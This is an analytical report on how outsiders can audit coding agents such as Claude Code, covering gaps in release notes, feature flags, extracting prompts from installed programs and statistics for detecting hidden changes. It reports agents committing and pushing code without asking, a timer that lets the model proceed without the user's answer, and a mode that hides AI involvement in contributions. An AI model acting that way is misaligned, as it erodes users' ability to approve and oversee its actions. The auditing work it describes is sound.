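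Anthropic's promise to test more broadly matters more here than its promise to go slowly, because a wider set of tests eventually exposed the damage from the April brevity instruction. But as worded, the promise covers changes that could "trade off against intelligence", so it doesn't clearly apply to a shorter plan, which might leave Claude's code just as good while making its mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch.

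Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. That would have helped in March, when employees had a different plan mode with an added interview phase. The code comment describes them as an untouched reference group, so the people who could most easily have complained to the engineer about a bad plan were not getting the shortened plans.

The remedies OpenAI promised included letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good and, in some cases, adding an early testing phase that people can choose to join. Volunteers know what they are taking part in, but they are probably keener and more forgiving than the average user, so their reactions can't replace those of a random group. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had made no special announcement of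 this update because it expected few people to notice, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes about what had changed.

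## What do release notes record, and what do audits based on them get wrong?

Anthropic publishes much more about Claude Code than OpenAI did about its GPT-4o update. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) has 35 entries for version 2.1.111 alone (released on 16 April 2026), and many entries across the changelog concern permissions. But it omits some of the changes that matter most to an audit, and others are easy to misdate or attribute to the wrong users.

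### What Claude Code's changelog contains

Some entries contain the information an auditor needs. On 1 July, Anthropic announced that certain background agents would commit and push their finished code and open a draft pull request "instead of stopping to ask". On 4 August, it changed this so that they would open a pull request only when the task called for one. Anthropic also records new safeguards, such as a June change that made auto mode block git commands that destroy uncommitted work unless the user had asked to discard it.

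The changelog also mentions feature flags, often because of bugs. According to Anthropic, until a fix on 6 March, Claude Code never refreshed its saved copies of flags it read early in startup, so some machines could keep using an old value across sessions after Anthropic changed it on its server. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.227*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes on the release-tracking site NewReleases, covers another flag bug. When a session started with an expired login, Claude Code evaluated flags without knowing the user's subscription plan. Anthropic fixed this on 10 August, four days before the plan began to affect a session's starting permission mode.

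Anthropic sometimes mentions a rollout, but the examples below give no percentages. The only entry for version 2.1.58 is "Expand Remote Control to more users". On 16 April, Anthropic described a tool for running PowerShell commands on Windows as "progressively rolling out". On 1 July, it made subagents run in the background by default and added that this was "previously a gradual rollout". An auditor can learn from that last entry that the rollout was over by 1 July, but not when it began or how many people had the new behaviour in June, so the audit should date the change as "no later than 1 July".

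### Five changes checked against the notes

The table compares five changes with the release notes from the same period.

| Change in 2026 | Release note | Date and users given | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default effort lowered to medium, 4 March | Yes, under 2.1.68 | 4 March; Opus 4.6 on Max and Team plans | Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic later listed as affected |
| Instruction to be brief, 16 April | None | None | The change and its removal on 20 April |
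| Plan-mode experiment, reported on 13 March | None from 4 to 20 March | None | The test, its groups and its end |
| Auto mode as the starting mode, 14 August | None among the additions and changes listed from 7 to 26 August, but a weekly digest announced it | In the digest: 14 August; Pro, Max and Team plans | The minimum version and several exceptions |
| Rule against unrequested commits dropped from Codex's instructions for newer models, by July | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

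Marking the Codex change "not checked" isn't evidence that OpenAI published nothing about it. The comparison also leaves out the release notes for GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Practice varies between vendors, though, since Mistral listed the removal of a similar rule from its agent Vibe.

To record a change properly, an auditor needs to know what changed, when it started, whom it affected and whether it ended. Release notes can omit or misstate any of these details.

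### Missed changes

The notes for 2.1.111 include several entries about Opus 4.7, the model for which Anthropic wrote the brevity instruction, but none about a limit on how much Claude writes. Anthropic published its post-mortem on 23 April, a week after the instruction took effect and three days after Anthropic removed it. A reader of the changelog had no way to know about the instruction during the four days when it was lowering the quality of Claude's code.

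In version 2.1.101, Anthropic fixed the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, but the release notes don't mention the fix. They do have an entry for a different bug, which made large sessions lose their context when users resumed them. An auditor looking for the cause of complaints about forgetfulness could easily blame the wrong bug.

Searching the March notes for plan mode is similarly misleading because it returns results. On 14 March, Anthropic fixed a bug that asked users to approve a plan they had already accepted, and on 20 March it hid an option for clearing the context. An auditor might reasonably conclude from these entries that Anthropic was recording its changes to plan mode that month, and miss that some subscribers were getting plans capped at 40 lines.

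Both the brevity instruction and the plan-mode test changed the text that Claude receives. Anthropic records some such changes. On 17 August, it noted that Claude was now instructed to use the user's account email only to identify the user, and not to send it to unrelated services unless asked. But its coverage is uneven. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.190* (2026), a third party's comparison of two builds, lists two new internal flags and new wording in several system prompts, including the instructions for plan mode. It dates the build to 24 June. Anthropic's changelog describes a release from that day, probably the same one, only as "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

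Whole versions can be missing as well. The April edition of the changelog goes from 2.1.98 straight to 2.1.101, yet a later entry lists 2.1.100 as the source of a bug that broke a keyboard shortcut. Somebody must have been running 2.1.100, and it behaved differently from the version before, but the changelog has no notes for it.

### Wrong dates

For the August switch to auto mode, an auditor could arrive at several wrong dates by reasonable methods.

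Anthropic's documentation gives 2.1.228 as the first version that could start in auto mode by default on macOS and Linux. That version came out on 11 August, so an auditor who dates the change by its minimum version is three days early. On native Windows, the same method gives the right day by coincidence, because the minimum version there, 2.1.233, came out on 14 August. The full notes for 2.1.233, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233*, have 20 entries, none about the new default.

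The notes for 2.1.228 contain one indirect trace of the switch. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228*, Anthropic removed an outdated warning that auto mode cost slightly more on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This fits the 7 August announcement, in which Anthropic stopped charging those subscribers for the classifier. But a reader who didn't already know about the switch would have no reason to connect the warning's removal to the announcement.

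The announcement has the right date, as does Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), a digest of that week's releases. But the digest covers versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.224, none of which could start in auto mode by default. An auditor who files each change under the versions at the top of the page would therefore attribute this one to versions that didn't have it. The digest labels the two other main features "v2.1.224" but labels this one "CLI", meaning the terminal program. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) uses the same label for the arrival of auto mode on the Pro plan. The missing version number may indicate that Anthropic controlled the change some other way, but two examples are too few to rely on.

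Someone who used only the changelog would make the largest error. The changelog records the later extensions of the auto mode default, on 25 September to sessions on outside providers or with telemetry off, and on 28 September to every plan and provider. Without the August announcement, that reader would naturally conclude that Pro, Max and Team subscribers also got auto mode by default in late September, about six weeks after most of them did.

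### Wrong users

The release note for the March effort change gives the right date but probably omits some of the affected users. It lists only Opus 4.6 users on the Max and Team plans, while Anthropic's post-mortem lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected too. When Anthropic raised the default again, it said that Pro and Enterprise users, API key users and customers of the cloud providers were moving up from medium effort. Either the March note left these groups out, or they had moved to medium on another date.

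The same notes show better than the post-mortem when the default effort went back up. According to the post-mortem, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. That day's changelog entry, for version 2.1.94, covers only users with API keys, customers of the cloud providers, and the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic did not record the same increase for Pro and Max subscribers, on either Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, until 22 April. A Max subscriber who kept the default would therefore have had medium effort for 49 days, rather than the 34 implied by the post-mortem. From 16 to 20 April, this subscriber would also have had the brevity instruction, although the post-mortem's dates suggest that the two problems never overlapped.

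The changelog's version seems more likely, because the 7 April entry lists the groups it applies to and Pro and Max aren't among them. Both dates could still be right if Anthropic raised the value for those two plans from its servers on 7 April and changed the built-in default only two weeks later. An auditor who trusted the polished explanation over the changelog would probably have got the date wrong.

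The August digest has the opposite fault, because it overstates who got the new default. It lists auto mode as the default for new sessions on three plans, but scripted runs and sessions that didn't fetch flags still started in Manual on those plans. A company with telemetry turned off on all its machines could have changed its rules based on the digest, even though its staff didn't have the new default.

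Many changelog entries concern these users without flags. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gained a feature on 14 April that summarises a session when the user returns to it. The next day, Anthropic enabled it for people with telemetry off. The `/loop` command, which repeats a prompt at intervals, appeared on 7 March, and on 11 March Anthropic fixed it being unavailable to people who had telemetry off or used outside cloud providers. In both cases, the first entry appears to apply to everyone, but the later entry shows that some users initially lacked the feature.

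A plausible technical reason for this pattern is that a program that fetches no flags can change its defaults only with a new version, which usually gets release notes. The changelog may therefore be most complete for users whose agents are changed least from the server, as it was for auto mode. The March effort note is a counterexample, since Anthropic recorded that change for Max and Team subscribers straight away.

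### Code mistaken for behaviour

A release note can correctly list a feature as part of a version even if the feature isn't running. In September, for example, a Claude Code session without fetched flags still didn't get the PowerShell tool by default on Windows machines with Git Bash installed. An auditor relying on the note of 16 April, five months earlier, could wrongly write that Claude Code on Windows has used PowerShell since version 2.1.111.

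The size of the resulting error depends on how slowly the vendor turns the feature on. Consider the invented version 3.0 from the start, whose check on deleting files shipped on 1 March and reached 5% of accounts on 10 March, 10% on 17 March and everyone on 2 April. Up to 1 April, the average account had the check for

7 × 0.05 + 16 × 0.10 = 1.95 days

out of 32. An auditor who assumed that everyone had it from the day of release would overstate its use by a factor of about 16. If that auditor then compared accidental deletions in March with those in February, the check would look almost useless even if it worked perfectly.

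An audit can also make the reverse mistake of attributing a change to a version's code just because the note is listed under that version. The only entry for 2.1.58 records an expansion of Remote Control to more users, which Anthropic could equally have made from its servers on the same day. The effort note under 2.1.68 makes it likely that the new default came with that version, but doesn't prove it. An auditor could test this by installing the previous version and checking which effort level it sends, but only while the servers still return the values they returned on the day of the release.

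### Reversals that never appear

Anthropic's release notes record some reversals. On 13 August, Anthropic extended permission checks to shell commands that read their input from a file. It withdrew the new check the next day in release 2.1.233 and wrote that a narrower version would return. An auditor can see both the addition and the withdrawal in the notes.

Anthropic's post-mortem places the removal of the brevity instruction in version 2.1.116, but none of the 24 entries in that release's notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.116*, mentions it. Since the notes omit both the start and the end, an auditor who used only the changelog would have a consistent history in which the instruction never existed. The history becomes more misleading when the auditor learns of the start from another source. For instance, an archived copy of the April prompt would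 show the 25-word limit, and nothing in the later notes would indicate that it had been removed.

The plan-mode test has the same problem. The public record of it consists of ramoz's complaint, made when it started, and the engineer's reply in a discussion thread, made when it ended. Someone who found only the complaint could go on believing for months that Claude Code limits some subscribers' plans to 40 lines.

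For an audit of permissions, an unrecorded reversal can be worse than an unrecorded change. A company may loosen its own rules in response to a release note about a new safety check. If the vendor then turns the check off with a kill switch, the company has neither the check nor its stricter rules, and the release notes still list the check.

### How documentation ages

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows how even careful, correct entries can go out of date. Its researchers used language-model searches to find 95 candidate agents. They selected 30, including Claude Code, that were general-purpose, could act with little supervision, and were either widely used or made by major developers. The researchers took the 1,350 entries, 45 for each agent, from public documents, websites, demonstrations and papers. They also tried some agents' interfaces but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved.

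The researchers had at least one other annotator review each entry, and they settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They also archived the web pages they cited and gave the 30 developers four weeks to send corrections, though only 4 made substantive comments. They found no public information for 227 entries.

The fields include each agent's approval requirements. On the Index's cutoff date, 31 December 2025, Claude Code asked before most commands and edits by default, and an entry with that default would have been correct. Auto mode, which did not yet exist, became the starting mode for most sessions on three subscription plans on 14 August 2026, 226 days after the cutoff. A reader who looked up Claude Code that September and overlooked the cutoff date would have had the wrong default for many subscribers, even though nobody at the Index had made a mistake.

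More reviewers wouldn't have helped, because they can catch a misread page but not a later change. The archived pages are still good evidence of what Anthropic had published by December, and the Index has a form for corrections. But somebody has to notice that an entry is out of date before submitting one, which is hard when the product's changelog doesn't record the change.

Anthropic changed Claude Code's starting mode for at least some users five times between 14 August and 16 October, too often for any yearly index to track. Three of the four intervals between those changes were shorter than the four weeks that the Index gave companies to comment, so an entry could have become outdated while Anthropic was still checking it. The entries that the researchers could fill in average only 14 words, which leaves little room for the plan, provider, session type and telemetry setting, all of which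 affected the starting mode.

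## What can outsiders recover from the installed program and its traffic?

A coding agent's harness runs on the user's own machine, so outsiders can check the release notes against the program, the files it saves and the requests it sends. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic added a timer to the questions Claude asks the user. If the user didn't answer within 60 seconds, Claude Code 2.1.198 told the model to continue without an answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, found the timer in the program but not in the release notes. A compression tool had renamed the relevant function `Thl`, but the message to the model was still readable.

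About six hours after Anthropic published the notes, a user complained on GitHub. Within another hour, someone had posted the name of an undocumented variable that controls the timer. On 3 July Anthropic turned the timer off by default, and this time it noted the change in the changelog. The user who complained was on Amazon Bedrock, where Claude Code doesn't fetch flags, so the timer very probably arrived with the new version and not through a flag.

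Alders had Claude do most of the investigation, and advises readers to reproduce any finding they rely on.

### Recording what each version sends

Claude Code's public repository doesn't contain the program's source code. For version 2.1.198, Alders found a single public commit, which changed only the changelog and a news feed. Outsiders who want to compare versions have to work from the released program.

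Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, explains how to do this for the text that Claude Code sends to its model:

1. Download an old version from npm, the public registry on which Anthropic publishes the program.
2. Remove the startup check that makes an outdated version exit. The name of the function that does this can change between versions, so cchistory searches for the wording of the error message and deletes the function around it.
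3. Add a few lines of code that copy every request and reply to a file. (A proxy between the program and the server would also work.)
4. Run the program with the prompt "hello" and save the system prompt, the tool definitions and anything Claude Code adds to the user's message.
5. Repeat this for every version and compare the results line by line.

Outsiders can search the program for its prompts, but many are templates that Claude Code fills in as it runs. The conversation files that Claude Code saves on the user's disk leave out the system prompt and the tools, according to Zechner.

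The method can find changes that affect oversight. Between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Anthropic deleted an instruction from Claude Code's prompt to explain any non-trivial shell command and why Claude was running it, especially if the command would change the user's system. Even if the permission checks stayed the same, users would have had less information when deciding whether to approve a command.

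Comparing versions also shows how much changed. When Anthropic launched Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, its announcement focused on checkpoints and a new VS Code extension. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) shows that the system prompt also shrank from 188 lines to 169, with 7 lines added and 26 removed, and the tool definitions from 869 lines to 851.

But a recording of "hello" captures only one situation. cchistory starts Claude Code with `-p`, the option for scripted runs, which omit some instructions. Other instructions depend on whether the user is in a git repository, which tools are available or whether a feature is on. For instance, the text that shortened the plans Claude Code wrote for some subscribers in March 2026 would not appear in a session that never entered plan mode.

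Reading a program's code can reveal behaviour that a recording of its traffic misses. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published by the developer Thereallo in June 2026, described a function in version 2.1.196 that altered the sentence giving the model today's date. According to the security firm Penligent, the function could swap the apostrophe in "Today's" for a similar-looking character and the hyphens in the date for slashes, depending on the gateway through which the user reached Claude. An Anthropic engineer called it an experiment, launched in March, to detect unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026) reports that the marker had been in the program since April but was not mentioned in any of the release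 notes.

Someone recording requests on a direct connection to Anthropic would presumably have seen only the ordinary date, and the apostrophe is easy to overlook even in a marked request. The code could show only how Claude Code marked requests, not what Anthropic's servers did with the marked ones, which is still undocumented according to Penligent.

### The public archives

Several volunteers and companies publish what they extract, so an auditor rarely has to start from nothing. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) takes prompt text directly from the compiled program. marckrenn's *Claude Code Changelog* (2025) tracks feature flags as well as prompts. SourcePulse's *phistory* describes an archive of seven command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex, Kimi, opencode, OpenClaw, Hermes and Pi.

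| Archive | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| cchistory | Runs each version and records one request | Claude Code from 1.0.0 |
| Piebald | Extracts text from the program | 515 prompts as of version 2.1.186 (22 June 2026), and a history of 216 versions since 2.0.14 |
| marckrenn | Extracts prompts, flags and command-line options | Claude Code releases; 81 prompt files in a copy from late May 2026 |
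| phistory | Runs each version and intercepts its requests; also extracts text from Claude Code | Seven agents, with hourly checks for new releases |

The counts depend as much on the archivists' methods as on Claude Code. Piebald's list grew from 350 prompts to 515 on 12 June because Piebald had expanded its coverage, not because Anthropic had written 165 new prompts. marckrenn warns that one prompt can appear in several files, that file names can change between versions, and that users should check the raw text before drawing strong conclusions from the statistics.

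Piebald describes the text in its archive as "guaranteed to be exactly what Claude Code uses". That is a fair claim about the wording, but Piebald also notes that Claude Code adds large portions of the text only under certain conditions. Finding an instruction in the archive therefore doesn't show that any particular user's model received it.

phistory records real requests, which is better evidence of what a model would receive, but of an unusual kind of session. It captures new releases through GitHub Actions, an automation service that normally starts each job on a clean machine. Each capture is therefore probably a first session, made before any flags arrive. That makes the archive good for comparing versions with each other and worse for learning what subscribers had on a given day.

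Piebald's collection also includes a two-part, 16,651-token prompt for a "security monitor" that decides which actions an autonomous agent may take. This is apparently the prompt for auto mode's classifier. An auditor could compare versions to find when Anthropic tightened or loosened a rule, a change the changelog may not record. Since September, though, Anthropic's servers have reviewed actions in many sessions, and they may use different rules from the ones in the program.

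Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's chat app, with a page for each model and a date for each revision. According to Willison, the page for Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt from 15 October 2025 and an update from 18 January 2026. His *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* turns these pages into a git history, which shows what changed between any two dates. Extracting prompts from Claude Code gives a date for each release, but not for changes made between releases.

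### From flag names to flag values

Anthropic minifies Claude Code before release, replacing the programmers' names for functions and variables with short, meaningless ones. Flag names generally survive because the program and the server must use the same name. An auditor can therefore search for them, and the built-in default is often next to the name. ramoz found the plan-mode experiment in the installed program, although nothing in the flag's name, `tengu_pewter_ledger`, suggests that it concerns plans. To learn what such a flag does, an auditor has to read the code that uses it.

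| Information | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|
| Flag names | Usually, by searching the program |
| Built-in defaults | Usually, from the code or by running the program with flag fetching off |
| The auditor's own current values | Usually, from the download or the copy saved on the machine |
| Rollout shares and targeting rules | Only if the vendor sends the rules to the user's machine |
| Other users' values | Only if those users share them |
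| Past values | Only if somebody saved them at the time |

Auditors can read the flag values their own installation receives by recording the server's response when the program fetches its flags, or look for the copy the program keeps on disk. Claude Code must keep such a copy, since Anthropic's March bug fix concerned saved flags that never refreshed. Auditors can also run the same version twice, once normally and once with `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS` set, and compare the prompts and tools in the two requests. Flags are a likely cause of any difference.

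An auditor who saves the flag values the server sends to an account every day can date a change for that account to within a day. Nobody can do this retrospectively, because the server sends current values even to an old version of the program.

An auditor can sometimes estimate a rollout share from a few accounts. This requires computing each account's bucket, which is possible if the auditor knows how the flag service assigns buckets and has the identifiers and any salt it uses. If an account in bucket 734 of 10,000 has the feature and one in bucket 1,310 doesn't, the share in a plain percentage rollout must be between 7.34% and 13.1%. But if the vendor excluded the second account for another reason, such as its country or plan, that account doesn't establish an upper limit.

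### When the server sends everyone the rules

Researchers once had a much better view of experiments on websites. Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* describes a Princeton study of Optimizely, a service that many sites use for A/B tests. Optimizely's script chose the version of the page in the visitor's browser, so every visitor received the site's complete list of experiments and the rules for who got each one.

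The Princeton team crawled the 100,000 most popular websites in January 2016 and found 3,306 that used Optimizely, with around 51,471 experiments averaging about 2.4 versions each. The researchers could read the names that companies gave to groups of visitors and the criteria for membership. The networking company Connectify had grouped eight countries under the label "Countries that are Likely to Pay". A fitness-tracker company targeted visitors from six IP addresses, whom it had labelled as spending more than $1,000, with a button that either offered more information or invited them to buy.

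An auditor could answer most questions about flags with an equivalent list for a coding agent. For example, the list would show that a check on deleting files was on for 5% of accounts, which plans the vendor had excluded, and what the other 95% had instead.

An auditor can find a flag's rollout percentage and targeting rules on the user's machine if the program evaluates the flag itself. In GrowthBook's published method, for example, the program needs both to compute an account's bucket. A vendor can instead have the program send account details to a server, which applies the rules and returns only the results, so the auditor never sees the percentage or the rules. An auditor can tell which method a program uses by checking whether the flag data it downloads contains conditions and percentages or only names and values.

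Vendors have honest reasons to keep the rules on a server. In the fitness company's case, two of the six addresses appeared to belong to a medical research institute and a news magazine, which may not have wanted every visitor to be able to see how much they spent.

Even the complete lists needed interpretation. Some of the "experiments" were ordinary bug fixes that developers delivered through Optimizely because it was quicker, and others had titles such as "delete me".

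### What the March 2026 source exposure added

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that translates minified code back into the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files, which people copied across GitHub within hours. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data.

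Outsiders could already extract prompts and flag names, so the source code mainly helped them follow the logic connecting the two. *how claude code builds a system prompt* (2026) uses the source to list the parts of the prompt and the conditions under which Claude Code includes each one. Recording a finished prompt shows which parts are in it, but not why they were included or what another user's prompt would contain.

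One of those conditions is whether the user works at Anthropic. At the time, Claude Code's instructions to the model said to "be extra concise" with outside users, but for employees they included a longer guide to writing clearly for a person who can't see most of the agent's work. Employees who used Claude Code every day were therefore testing a somewhat different agent from the one customers had.

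The source also included features that outsiders couldn't have run. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* describes one that removes signs of AI involvement when Anthropic's employees contribute to public projects. The build process deletes it from the public version, so outsiders couldn't have found it by inspecting an installed copy. Someone who read only the source could have wrongly concluded that every user had it.

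The exposure didn't reveal what Anthropic's servers were sending to users, and a snapshot of the source soon goes out of date. Willison later reported that Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%.

### Why a dormant flag shows so little

Much of the coverage treated the source code as a product roadmap. Axios reported dozens of flags for features that seemed finished but hadn't shipped, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. But the article acknowledged that one of its examples, controlling Claude Code from a phone or another browser, had already reached users, so readers could not tell from the flag alone whether the feature was live.

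A vendor may also put a finished feature behind a flag before deciding whether to release it. According to Willison, the Claude Code team gives features to Anthropic's employees first and ships only those they keep using. Some flags therefore belong to features that the team will drop.

Code can also stay in a program after the behaviour it controlled has been turned off. On 9 November 2026, four months after turning off the 60-second timer by default, Anthropic mentioned an "undocumented" timeout field in the same question tool. An auditor who found that field in an autumn version could easily report that Claude still stops waiting after a minute.

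Dormant text sometimes becomes live. The March source already contained the word limits of April's brevity instruction, but applied them only to Anthropic's employees. *how claude code builds a system prompt* published them on 4 April, twelve days before Anthropic applied them to everyone. A reader of that article could have seen the limits in advance, but could not have told which of the employee-only instructions would be extended to everyone.

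Dormant flags and instructions are therefore most useful as a list of things to check for. An auditor who knows about a dormant 25-word limit can search each day's recorded prompts for it to find the day it first appears.

### Records that customers can export

Companies can collect evidence without taking the program apart. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how Claude Code can send records of its activity to a company's own systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. This is off by default. When a company turns it on, Claude Code records an event for each permission decision, with the tool, whether the call was accepted or rejected, and the source of the decision, such as a person's approval or a rule that allowed the call without a prompt. Anthropic offers similar events for Cowork, its agent for office work.

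Soldani adds that changes in permission mode can be exported, and that an identifier links all the events resulting from a single prompt. A company with these records could have seen its employees' sessions move to auto mode in August or September, regardless of what was in the release notes. It could also have counted how many actions each employee approved before and after the move.

These records would show the effect of a flag but not the flag itself. The standard attributes that Claude Code attaches to every event don't include flag values, and they include the version number only if the company turns on a separate option. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex attaches the version, model, account and sign-in method to each event, but the shared attributes it lists don't include flags either. If two employees on the same version had different permission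 decisions, an auditor could see the difference in the logs but couldn't tell from them what caused it.

On 3 November Anthropic added the user's plan, seat type and model provider to Claude Code's records. In August, the permission mode a session started in had depended partly on the plan and provider, so these fields would have explained much of the variation between users then.

Soldani writes that an organisation with these exports "can answer an auditor". The exports can show what the agent did and who approved it, but they may not be enough to explain why its behaviour changed on a particular day.

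Another option records the complete text of each request, including the system prompt and the tool definitions. This is an official way to get much of what cchistory gets by altering the program, and it covers employees' real sessions instead of a test message. A company that had this option on in April would have recorded the brevity instruction from the first affected session. By default, Anthropic cuts the text off at 60 KB when it is stored in the event itself. The first request that Paixão and colleagues intercepted from version 2.1.243 was longer than that, so a company needs the setting that saves complete requests to files. Those files will also contain the company's source code and its employees' conversations, so it has to protect them.

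The exports cover a little of what happens on the server, such as a retry on a different model after a refusal. They can't record an instruction the server adds after the request arrives, or a change to the server-side permission check's rules.

### Legal and practical limits

Software licences often forbid reverse engineering, so an auditor should read the terms before altering a program or publishing its code. Anthropic sent a takedown notice after outside developers reverse-engineered Claude Code, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Axios. Official exports are safer for a company that depends on its account. The decision is harder for an independent researcher who wants to publish findings about the code, because losing access to the product would also end the research.

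Minification makes inspection slower without preventing it. The meaningless names it produces can change from one version to the next, so directly comparing two versions may turn up many differences that don't affect behaviour. Text such as prompts and error messages is easier to follow, which is why cchistory uses an error message to find the function it needs to remove. A changed number or condition is much harder to spot if no text changes with it. The 60-second timer was relatively easy to find because Claude Code had to send the model a plain-English explanation of the missing answer.

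## Can repeated testing reveal a hidden change?

A change on a vendor's servers can alter what the agent does without leaving a trace in the installed program. An auditor can look for such a change by giving the agent the same tasks every week and counting, for instance, how often it commits code without being asked. This works only if at least one test account has the change and the auditor runs enough tasks to distinguish its effect from the agent's normal variation.

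### How many accounts?

Suppose that a vendor has turned a change on for a share *p* of accounts. A randomly chosen account lacks the change with probability 1 − p, and n independent accounts all lack it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one of them has it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) accounts, rounded up.

| Share of accounts with the change | Accounts needed |
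|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5 |

Testing the same accounts more often doesn't improve these odds, because an account's bucket for a flag stays the same. They improve as the rollout grows. On average, the first of 29 accounts gets a feature when the rollout reaches about 3.3% (1/30) of accounts, so a panel of that size should receive most features well before full rollout. But if an experiment stays at 1% of accounts until the vendor ends it, the panel has only a 25% chance of including an account in it.

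The formula assumes that the auditor's accounts are a random sample of the vendor's customers, which they rarely are. If the auditor opened every account in the same week, on the same plan and in the same country, a single targeting rule can exclude them all. If the vendor assigns changes by organisation, twenty accounts in one company's workspace count as a single account.

In April 2026, Anthropic's head of growth described a change to its subscription plans as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups, according to Fortune (2026). By the formula, an auditor would have needed 149 accounts, all opened during the test, because older accounts were not part of it.

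Test accounts are also unusual in that they have little history and their sessions tend to be short and new. Anthropic says it considers how much it trusts an account when its safety classifiers check requests, so a new test account could end up on a weaker model more often than an established account.

### How many runs?

Having the change on a test account is enough if the change is visible, such as a new tool in the agent's request. A change in how often the agent does something takes many runs to measure. Let p₁ be the share of runs with an unrequested action before the change and p₂ the share after it. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each period is

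n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power).

If unrequested actions double from 5% to 10% of runs, the auditor needs about 430 runs before the change and 430 after to detect it. At $1.47 a run, the cost of one task in Runpod's benchmark of plan mode, all the runs would cost about $1,270.

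If only a tenth of the auditor's accounts have the change, the average across all accounts rises from 5% to 5.5%. The auditor then needs about 31,000 runs in each period, at a total cost of roughly $92,000, because the difference is a tenth as large and the formula for the number of runs divides by the square of the difference.

Analysing each account separately avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. With 29 accounts and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 77%. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares many features of a model's writing at once and so faces the same problem. One of its remedies is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With that correction, each of the 29 accounts needs about 870 runs before and 870 after, or about 50,000 altogether, so separate analysis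 does little to reduce the number of runs.

Big changes take far fewer runs to detect. If an agent used to ask a question in half of its runs and now asks in a tenth of them, about 17 runs in each period are enough. Rare harms take many runs to observe at all. If an agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of 1,000, an auditor needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same formula as for accounts.

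### Benchmarks that run every day

A public daily benchmark would spread this cost over everyone who used the results. DailyBench tried this by testing five models four times a day through their APIs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. DailyBench did not test coding agents, which cost more to test because their tasks take many more steps.

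Even a well-funded tracker would have struggled to detect the changes of spring 2026. If a tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day and Claude Code usually solves 60% of them, the daily score will often be off by ten percentage points by chance alone. Anthropic's April instruction to be brief lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%. If that means three percentage points, the tracker would need about 4,200 runs before the change and another 4,200 after it to detect the drop. Each set would take about 85 days, but the instruction was in place for only four. Reusing the same tasks every day removes some of the noise, but probably not nearly enough.

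A daily score would reveal a large, lasting drop in quality. It can't show whether the agent has started doing things nobody requested unless someone also counts those actions.

A score also applies only to the harness that produced it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who felt deceived because Anthropic had changed Claude Code's system prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one.

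### More sensitive signals

Researchers who monitor model APIs need far fewer runs because they measure something more sensitive to changes than success at a task. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record these logarithms. Almost any change to the model's weights will shift them slightly.

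The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes each request together with other people's, so the method compares averages over repeated requests. It then shuffles the earlier and later readings together many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five open models, some barely changed. They scored it by the chance that it rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.915, against 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing (MET), an earlier method that compares the wording of longer answers. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for MET.

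They also monitored 189 live endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of which were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the 37 are probably duplicates, because the same changes appeared on the free and paid versions of an endpoint.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues set a very strict threshold to limit false alarms, and asked some of the providers about the changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also requires the provider to return the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

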